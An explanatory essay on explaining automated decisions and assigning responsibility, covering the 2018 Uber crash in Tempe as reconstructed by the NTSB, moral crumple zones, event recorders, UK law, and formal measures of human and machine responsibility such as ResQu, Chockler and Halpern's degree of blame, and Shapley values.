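| End-to-end systems: one network for most stages | Heat maps, text and maps of what the system detected | Mainly developers |

The review lists only seven methods with user studies: six for prediction or planning, one for end-to-end systems, and none for perception or control. Kuznietsov and colleagues share Atrey and colleagues' doubts about heat maps. They also note that errors are easier to trace in a car with separate stages than in an end-to-end system, because an investigator can inspect what one stage passed to the next.

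How a person in the car can use an explanation depends on the level of automation. In a level 3 car, the driver may do other things but has to be ready to take over. If the display shows a planned lane change and the reason for it, she might have time to object. At levels 4 and 5, nobody has to watch the road, and the passenger may have no way to intervene. An explanation may still help her demand that the company account for the car's actions.

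### When the simulator is wrong

An investigator may use a simulator to find out why the car acted as it did, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. To explain the car's decision, the simulator needs the car's own planner and predictions, including any mistaken ones. For example, if the car pulled out because it wrongly expected a van to turn off, the simulator needs to reproduce that prediction. But to work out what would have happened if the car had waited, the simulator has to predict what the van would really have done.

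CEMA explains the car's decisions using the same predictions the car used to make them. When the car enters a junction without stopping, the passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision. CEMA answers that it would not have, because the other vehicle had stopped and was turning left. IGP2 had inferred the left turn by assuming that the other driver was behaving rationally. But a driver who had stopped to read a message might have driven straight on. In that case, CEMA would be reassuring the passenger on the basis of the same wrong prediction that had put her in danger.

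Gyevnar and colleagues' test with vaguer predictions doesn't rule this out. CEMA still gave the same reasons for the car's decision, but the test didn't show that the simulated traffic behaved like real traffic.

A simulator can also leave out the real cause. CEMA's tests assumed that the car had exact data on the position and speed of every vehicle. If the car's cameras had missed a cyclist, and the simulator started from the car's data, the cyclist would be missing from every alternative. CEMA can also cite only the features its designers listed, such as speed, acceleration and manoeuvres. If the car changed lanes because of a puddle, and puddles were not listed, CEMA would have to give some other reason.

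After a real crash, such as the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, an investigator can start a simulation from the recorded data and check whether it reproduces what the car did. The simulation's results for alternative events are more credible if it does and deserve little weight if it doesn't, but the investigator can check only the actual events this way. Chembu and colleagues faced this limit when they created paths for altered traffic scenes. They could reject paths that hit something or left the road, but no recording could show what a human driver would have done in those scenes.

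## The 2018 fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's record of its software's computations to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

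### The last six seconds

The driving system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

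Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and started again. This happened to Herzberg repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
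| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors tracked Herzberg across the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown she was crossing. When it kept one classification long enough to build a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to that class. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it continued to classify that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one.

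At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber had programmed the system to do nothing for one second in such an emergency, while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

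If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the system would brake. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again with about one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

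The one-second suppression of braking may have mattered less than it seems. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, but only if the brakes had reached that force immediately. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. By then it was too late for gentler braking to work because the system had failed to predict her path.

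### What the car's log left out

The log recorded when each classification, prediction and action occurred. Uber supplied it and played it back for the investigators. Volvo's recording modules, which kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data, let the NTSB check the car's movements independently. They did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators had to rely on Uber for that information.

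The log also didn't show why Uber had designed the system this way, so the company had to give its reason for action suppression. Uber and Volvo together explained why the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, but the phone was out of view. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

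The video from the front of the car makes the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which seems to fit Vasquez's statement to police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But four nights later, police placed an officer in dark clothing at the roadside with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the same car could see her from 637 feet away. The driver was moving at only 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the test doesn't show when Vasquez would have noticed Herzberg.

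Interviews and company documents showed that Uber had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could watch video of the operators but rarely did, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

### What each party could have known and changed

| Party | What they knew or could have known | What they could have changed |
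|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uber banned phone use; pedestrians often crossed away from crosswalks; the car might need her to intervene | She could watch the road, and brake or steer at any time |
| Engineers | The software discarded positions and did not expect people to cross mid-block; in an emergency it relied on the operator | They could keep the positions, warn the operator earlier and allow braking to soften a crash |
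| Managers | Some operators used their phones; people watch reliable automation poorly | They could keep the second operator, review the videos and appoint safety staff |
| State of Arizona | Companies were testing unfinished systems on public roads | It could require a safety plan and review it before allowing tests |

The NTSB did not examine what individual engineers or managers knew, but the company had many chances to learn. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its training included jaywalking pedestrians. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

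Uber's later changes show that safer choices were feasible. It made the software keep an object's earlier positions, removed action suppression, put a second operator back in the car and left Volvo's safety systems on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Volvo's simulation of its own standard system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the scene on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

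Volvo also simulated its collision warning, which sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That left little time to react, but an operator who was looking down could have heard the warning and would not have seen even a better display of the software's reasoning.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

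Prosecutors pursued the operator but not the company. In March 2019, eight months before the final report, the county attorney handling the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a corporation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and NHPR reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, the original charge carried at least a year in prison, and under the plea agreement her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

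### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they used instead was wrong. Early news coverage mostly blamed human error. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiry had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the public heard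 of them.

Elish discusses the Tempe crash using the preliminary findings, and much of what emerged later supports her argument. Within days of the crash, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator, Vasquez, were possible. She was later the only person convicted. The car was designed to rely on her in an emergency but not to warn her when she had to act. Uber had also removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which left little to compensate for a lapse in her attention.

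Vasquez arguably had more than minimal control over the car. She could see the road and had a working brake pedal, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island depended on faulty instruments. She had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

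Her best defence is that supervising a reliable machine makes people inattentive. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and cites research that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. This would excuse much of her inattention if her mind had wandered after an hour of uneventful driving. But the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so her distraction looks more like a choice than a lapse. The 18 earlier cases show that other operators also broke the phone rule. Nobody can say how common this was, because Uber did not record how often it checked.

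On these facts Vasquez met both conditions for moral responsibility. She knew her job was to watch the road, and she could have stopped the car. Elish's idea fits better as a claim about her share of the blame. Uber's managers could have expected some operators to stop paying attention, and they controlled nearly all the safeguards against it. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family, but no court examined whether any manager was to blame.

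### What an event record should contain

The Tempe investigation suggests what a useful record has to include:

- **Sensor data.** These showed where Herzberg was from 5.6 seconds before impact, so investigators could work out when an attentive driver could have seen her.
- **Classifications and predictions.** Without these, investigators would have known that the car failed to brake but not that its software had kept losing track of her path.
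- **Rejected options.** The log included the plan to steer right and the braking that the system held back.
- **Software version.** All of Uber's cars of this model used the same version, so the fault was not peculiar to one car.
- **Handovers.** The system had been driving for 19 minutes and gave its first alert of the emergency 0.2 seconds before impact.

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry a recorder of this kind, which they called an ethical black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares it with an aircraft's flight recorder, which typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event recorder, which may keep only 30 seconds. The black box would also record the high-level decisions of the robot's software. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) applies the idea to automated driving and includes the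 driver's behaviour in the record. The record is intended for the robot's users as well as investigators. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), a draft standard, suggests that a robot could use its record to answer a user who asks why it just did something.

The proposal leaves practical questions open, which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists: which data to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. Protecting privacy is difficult because the evidence about Vasquez came from continuous video of an employee at work. Investigators also need other evidence to compare with the record. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident, after which volunteer investigators interviewed witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the black box data.

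Current rules for road vehicles require much less than an ethical black box. The US standard for event data recorders covers data such as speed and braking, and applies only to cars whose makers choose to fit a recorder. It long required five seconds of pre-crash data, and a rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires time-stamped records of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. California requires makers of the automated cars it approves for public use to store sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision. None of these three rules requires a record of how the software classified an object or which options it rejected.

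In Tempe, a record limited to handovers would have been unfair to Vasquez, the operator, because it would have given investigators good evidence of her failure and almost none of the software's. It would have shown that the system was on and reported no fault, and that she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance who is responsible for an automated car in Great Britain. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that it drives safely and legally. Some cars will also need a person on board who can take over, called the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how it drives, but loses this protection after failing to respond in time to a demand to take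 over. The car must issue that demand clearly and allow enough time to respond, which Uber's system did not do.

A company that withholds or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies as a result. Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. These rules settle liability and much of accountability without anyone having to show that an individual deserved blame.

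The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the main protections for users do not yet apply in October 2026.

Even when they do, they will not protect someone in Vasquez's position. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A test car with a safety operator does not meet that definition, so the operator would still face prosecution as its driver.

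## Calculating a person's share in an outcome

The investigators of the Tempe crash listed the people and organisations that contributed to it but did not estimate how much each contributed. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate this. Their methods can give one person a score of zero and a score of one for the same act.

In a cheese factory in Israel, a control-room operator watches 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, he presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If he presses the button then, he ruins the milk. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) tried to calculate his share in causing such a loss.

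### Entropy and the human share

They used a formula from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It measures how much uncertainty about the final action remains once we know what the system did. The unit is Shannon's entropy, in bits:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

The sum runs over the possible actions *z*, each with probability *p*(*z*). The entropy is 1 bit if a person is equally likely to act or not, about 0.72 bits if she acts 80% of the time, and 0 if she always acts.

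Let *Z* be the final action and *Y* everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains when we know *Y*. The human share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The model assumes that the remaining uncertainty can only come from the person. Her share is 0 if the system's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of that output.

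As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and the operator acts only on alarms, in 80% of them.

1. She acts 40% of the time overall, so *H*(*Z*) is 0.97 bits.
2. When the alarm is silent, she never acts, so there is no uncertainty. When it sounds, there are 0.72 bits. The average is 0.36.
3. Her share is 0.36 / 0.97, or about 0.37.

Now suppose the system adds a persuasive explanation to every alarm, and she acts on 95% of them. Her share falls to about 0.14. An explanation that exposed false alarms would have a different effect. If one alarm in five is false, and she has no other way to tell which, the results are:

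| Explanation | Alarms she acts on | Correct responses to alarms | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; she ignores one alarm in five at random | 80% | 68% | 0.37 |
| Persuasive; she ignores one in twenty at random | 95% | 77% | 0.14 |
| Exposes false alarms; she ignores only those | 80% | 100% | 0.37 |

Her share is the same whether she guesses or makes no mistakes. If she ignored the alarm and tossed a coin, her share would be 1. The formula measures her influence over the action, whether or not that influence comes from good judgement.

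The 0.37 in the last row also depends on treating the alarm as the system's only output. The full definition of *Y* includes everything the automation measured. If the explanation displays a sensor reading and she rejects every alarm with a bad reading, the system's data determine her choice, so her share is zero even if the explanation helps her make every decision correctly. Her share would be larger if she compared the reading with something she knew independently.

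### Better machines and smaller shares

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. They assumed a rational person who knows how good the weapon's software is, wants the same results as its designers and has separate evidence of her own, such as a camera image when the software uses radar. Her share in the outcome falls as the software gets better at telling targets from other objects. It is below 20% when the software's sensitivity (the *d′* of signal detection theory) is more than double hers, and close to zero when it is more than triple hers.

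Her share rises again if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, because she then has reason to overrule even a very accurate system.

They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are "misleading", since a person can have the final decision and contribute almost nothing to it. They also find that her share can be the same whether she has to approve each attack or can only veto it. But the model doesn't account for time. A person with only a few seconds to veto an attack may not do so in time, whereas an attack that needs her approval can't go ahead until she gives it.

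### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what 60 students in Tel Aviv did. The students played quality inspectors and judged whether a product was defective from the length of a rectangle that represented it. Defective products tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact products. A red or green signal showed the verdict of a classification system.

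Half of the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart (*d′* = 1), and half had easier ones (*d′* = 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak system (*d′* = 1) and a strong one (*d′* = 2.3). The theoretical share is the share a rational person would have had. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share from the students' choices and took the felt share from how the students rated their own contribution.

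| Student and system | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were roughly right except when weak students had a strong system. These students overruled the system far too often, apparently because they overestimated their own ability. Their larger share in the outcome came partly from mistakes they added. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the system, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to copy its signals.

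In a second experiment, 30 more students worked with the harder rectangles and used two strong systems. One weighted mistakes the same way as the students' own payoffs. The other was tuned so strongly toward catching defects that it showed red for about 80% of products, only half of which were defective. The students' measured share was 43% with the balanced system and 85% with the one that gave many false alarms. The model predicted 12% and 73%. Some of the extra share with the second system came from overruling green signals, which were right 99% of the time.

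Across the six average results, theoretical and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, though in two of them the shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. Felt and measured shares had a correlation of 0.94, but the students' opinion of the system explained their sense of responsibility better than their measured share did. If this holds outside the laboratory, a display that makes a system look more capable could make an operator feel less responsible without changing what she does.

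### The operator at the cheese factory

The factory's alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90% accuracy, whether a container was empty. So even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. To check, he has to leave the control room for 15 minutes and climb a ladder, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The cheapest policy is always to press the button, so the alert determines what he does and his share in the outcome is zero.

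Douer and colleagues then told five employees a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert half an hour after the shift supervisor had filled the container, which cost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four (the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker) held him fully responsible. In another story, the operator climbed up to check and found that the alert was correct. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay.

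Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but warn that managers may blame operators who were right to trust a machine. They also cite the student experiments as evidence that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves, although in the published results, the students judged their own and others' responsibility similarly.

The managers said the operator should have called the supervisor, and their case is stronger than his calculated share of zero would indicate. A full container lasts about four hours, so an alert after half an hour would have looked odd to anyone who knew when it had been filled. The calculation includes only two actions, flushing the container and climbing the ladder, and leaves out calling the supervisor. It also uses the operator's average accuracy, although his doubts should count for more in some cases than in others. An alert that added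 "last filled 30 minutes ago" would have given him a reason to call before he pressed the button.

### Structural causal models

ResQu averages over many decisions. Douer and Meyer designed it for choosing between systems in advance, so it is a poor guide to who caused one particular loss. For this, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a structural causal model, which describes a situation as a set of variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. For the lost milk, the model might be:

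- *Alert* = 1 if the sensor reports an empty container.
- *Press* = 1 if *Alert* = 1.
- *Ruined* = 1 if *Press* = 1 and the container holds milk.

Outside factors, such as whether the sensor has short-circuited, set the starting values. We can work out what would have happened if the operator had not pressed the button by replacing the second equation with *Press* = 0 and recalculating the rest. The milk survives in that case, so pressing the button was a cause of the loss.

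This simple test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, yet the voters together caused it. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow other variables to change first and count the changes. Let *N* be the smallest number of changes after which the outcome depends on the act in question. Then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*N* + 1),

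and it is 0 if the act was not a cause at all. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side scores 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose a program and an operator each start a flushing pump by mistake, and either pump alone would have ruined the milk. The loss depends on the operator's mistake only if we first undo the program's, so *N* is 1 and each scores 1/2. Suppose instead that there is one pump, which starts only if both the program and the operator confirm that the container is empty. If both wrongly confirm this, correcting either mistake would save the milk, so each scores 1. The Tempe crash was probably like the second case, because either a better prediction by the software or an attentive operator could have prevented it.

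These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. In the factory, the false alert and the operator's button press each have a degree of 1, although his share under ResQu is zero. Both results are correct. Over many alerts, he adds nothing to what the sensor reports, but on this occasion the milk was lost because he pressed the button.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility. But a person's score depends on what the modeller treats as possible, so two investigators who agree on every fact could still give the same person different scores. In one of the original examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Suzy scores 1 if the modeller allows a case in which Billy throws accurately but somehow misses, and 1/2 if the modeller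 rules that case out.

### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility ignores what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given her beliefs before she acted:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

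For the factory operator who has seen only the alert, the chance that the container holds milk is 0.00025, so his degree of blame for pressing the button is also 0.00025. If he had known when the supervisor filled it, he might have put the chance at 0.9, and his degree of blame would be 0.9 too. An explanation that shows the filling time therefore increases his blame if he presses the button, but also lets him avoid blame by not pressing it. A misleading explanation can lower his degree of blame without reducing the harm. If his screen wrongly shows that the sensor passed a test that morning, he has less reason to doubt the alert, but pressing the button still ruins the milk.

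The formula does not specify which beliefs a court should use to calculate blame, which is a legal and moral question. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, his degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked. His degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what he should have known.

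Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral judgements. They accept that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

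### Teams and Shapley values

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) applies these definitions to teams whose members each have a task. In its example, one agent lays cables for traffic signals and another then surfaces the road above them. If only one agent fails, that agent scores 1 for the plan's failure. If both fail, each scores 1/2. If ten agents each had a necessary task and all of them failed, each would score 1/10.

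The model also records whether an agent intended to do a task and whether the task was possible. If the second agent surfaces the road too early, the first can no longer lay the cables, and an investigator can trace the missing cables to the early surfacing. A computer can find the scores efficiently, even for a large plan, if each step has only one possible set of preparatory steps, but other plans may take far longer.

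*N* depends only on the quickest way to make someone's conduct matter, and *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that this ignores how many such ways there are. Suppose that only a supervisor working with at least one of two operators could have stopped an accident. All three score 1/2, although only the supervisor was indispensable.

Shapley values separate them:

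1. List every order in which the three people could join a group. There are six.
2. In each order, give the credit to the person whose arrival first makes the group able to stop the accident.
3. Average each person's credit over all the orders.

The supervisor makes the difference in four of the six orders and each operator in one, so the supervisor gets 2/3 and each operator 1/6.

Shapley values add up to 1, which makes them convenient for dividing damages. But when two parties both err, each gets 1/2 whether either error alone would have caused the harm or both were needed, a distinction that 1/(*N* + 1) keeps. Someone whose mistake alone was enough to prevent a rescue also appears less responsible when others turn out to have made the same mistake.

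### Judging agents by what they should have known

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley values tend to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They also think an AI system should be judged by the standard it ought to meet, not only by its actual effect on the outcome.

They begin with the decision to use a system at all. Its blameworthiness is the amount by which it raises the probability of an error, compared with leaving the work to people:

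δ = max{0, *P*(error with AI and human review) − *P*(error with people alone)}.

They then reduce this figure if the system saves money or time. This is a debatable moral choice, because it means a hospital bears less blame for the same number of extra errors if its software was cheap to run.

For individual errors, they consider a system that decides alone when it is confident and passes the case to a person when it is not. They ask whether the person alone would have made the same error, and whether the system asked for help. They tested the scheme on software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays:

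| Would the doctor alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible | Errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The doctor | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking | 83 |
| No | Assumed not | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking | 73 |

The middle row shows how the scheme differs from a purely causal one. In those 83 cases, asking the doctor would not have changed the result. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible for not asking, because an uncertain system should always allow for the possibility that a person could help. If a machine cannot bear responsibility, as Sparrow argued, the designer bears all of it.

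The "doctor" in this test was a stronger neural network, so the counts illustrate the method but are not evidence about real doctors. The scheme also assigns responsibility for a flagged error to the doctor, whether she was careless or the X-ray was unreadable. And it does not properly account for a doctor who would have been right alone but was misled by the AI's output after it flagged the case for help. Persuasive explanations are most likely to cause harm in that situation.

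Their other test does not follow their own formula. They replaced one of two essay graders with GPT-4, measured the agreement with the original grades as 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and reported the remaining 0.522 as blameworthiness. They did not subtract the disagreement expected between two human graders.

### Explaining an action by scoring its causes

The same arithmetic can explain why a machine acted as it did. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents MeanRESP, a method for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each result. MeanRESP builds on an earlier scoring method, RESP, and gives scores to the variables in the agent's calculation rather than to people.

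Suppose a self-driving car waits behind a parked truck, and the passenger asks why it doesn't overtake. Waiting is the fact, and overtaking is the foil, the alternative the passenger asks about. The method builds a causal model of how the car chose, then looks for variables that could have made it overtake if their values had been different. A variable scores 1/(1 + |*W*|), where |*W*| is the number of other variables that would have to change with it. If removing an oncoming van is enough to make the car overtake, the van scores 1. If the car would also overtake with a wider road and a higher reward for saving time, but not with just one of these changes, each scores 1/2. The software puts the strongest causes into a sentence, such as "The car is waiting because a van is coming."

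Nashed and colleagues can run the search over different parts of the model, so an investigator can trace a cause among the rewards to the people who set them, or a cause among the probabilities to those who estimated how traffic behaves. The method finds the causes exactly for some planning problems and approximates them for others, including neural networks. Participants in a user study preferred its explanations to those of earlier methods, though this doesn't show that they understood the car better.

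They chose this approach over Shapley values partly because methods based on them usually score one input at a time and can miss the effect of changing several together. Different plausible ways of applying Shapley values to the same system can also give different answers.

### Does a small share excuse anyone?

Suppose all ten marksmen in the firing squad have live bullets, and any one shot would have killed the prisoner. One man's shot would matter only if the other nine held their fire, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Shapley values would also give each man 1/10. Each also has a degree of blame of 1/10, the same as when only one rifle was loaded. Yet a man who knows he is firing a deadly shot is surely not in the same moral position as one who knows he probably isn't. Dividing the causes of a death among ten people does not divide the guilt in the same way, because each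 of them had the knowledge and control to refuse.

An operator may also have made her own ResQu share small. Someone who presses a button at every alarm without looking has a share of zero, and so does the factory operator who presses it every time because that is the best policy. Douer and Meyer recognise that causal responsibility differs from the duties of a role, and their theoretical and measured shares can help to tell these two people apart. If the theoretical share is 69% and an operator's measured share is close to zero, she could have contributed much more than she did, which is evidence of overreliance. If the theoretical share is itself close to zero, her employer has given her a duty that she can hardly perform, and it would be unfair to blame her for failing to catch the machine's mistakes.

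These calculations include the people who bought the system or set its limits only if the modeller adds them. An investigator who models only the alarm and the operator will divide the responsibility between those two, even if installing the alarm was reckless.

Requiring operators to always have a large share would also be unwise, because a company could meet that requirement by making its warnings worse. In the second student experiment, a large number of false alarms roughly doubled the human share.

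## A drone overseer whose choices are restricted

When very good software chooses the action and the operator only presses the button, her calculated share in the outcome is close to zero. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in that position still feel responsible when something goes wrong.

### Ten flights with a delivery drone

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone, with readings such as battery level, wind speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as a broken camera or strong wind. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six options appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds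 to choose one or reject them all.

A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system never greyed it out. Participants with only one selectable action could therefore save the drone by pressing that button in time. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

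People with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than people in any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to felt responsibility. The one-action group decided faster and more accurately, though the design almost guaranteed their greater accuracy. The other three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy over the first nine flights.

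Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove unsuitable actions without making people feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. But removing them hardly improved decisions, probably because the software ruled out mistakes that few people would have made anyway. The researchers had left in the wrong actions that participants in an earlier study chose most often.

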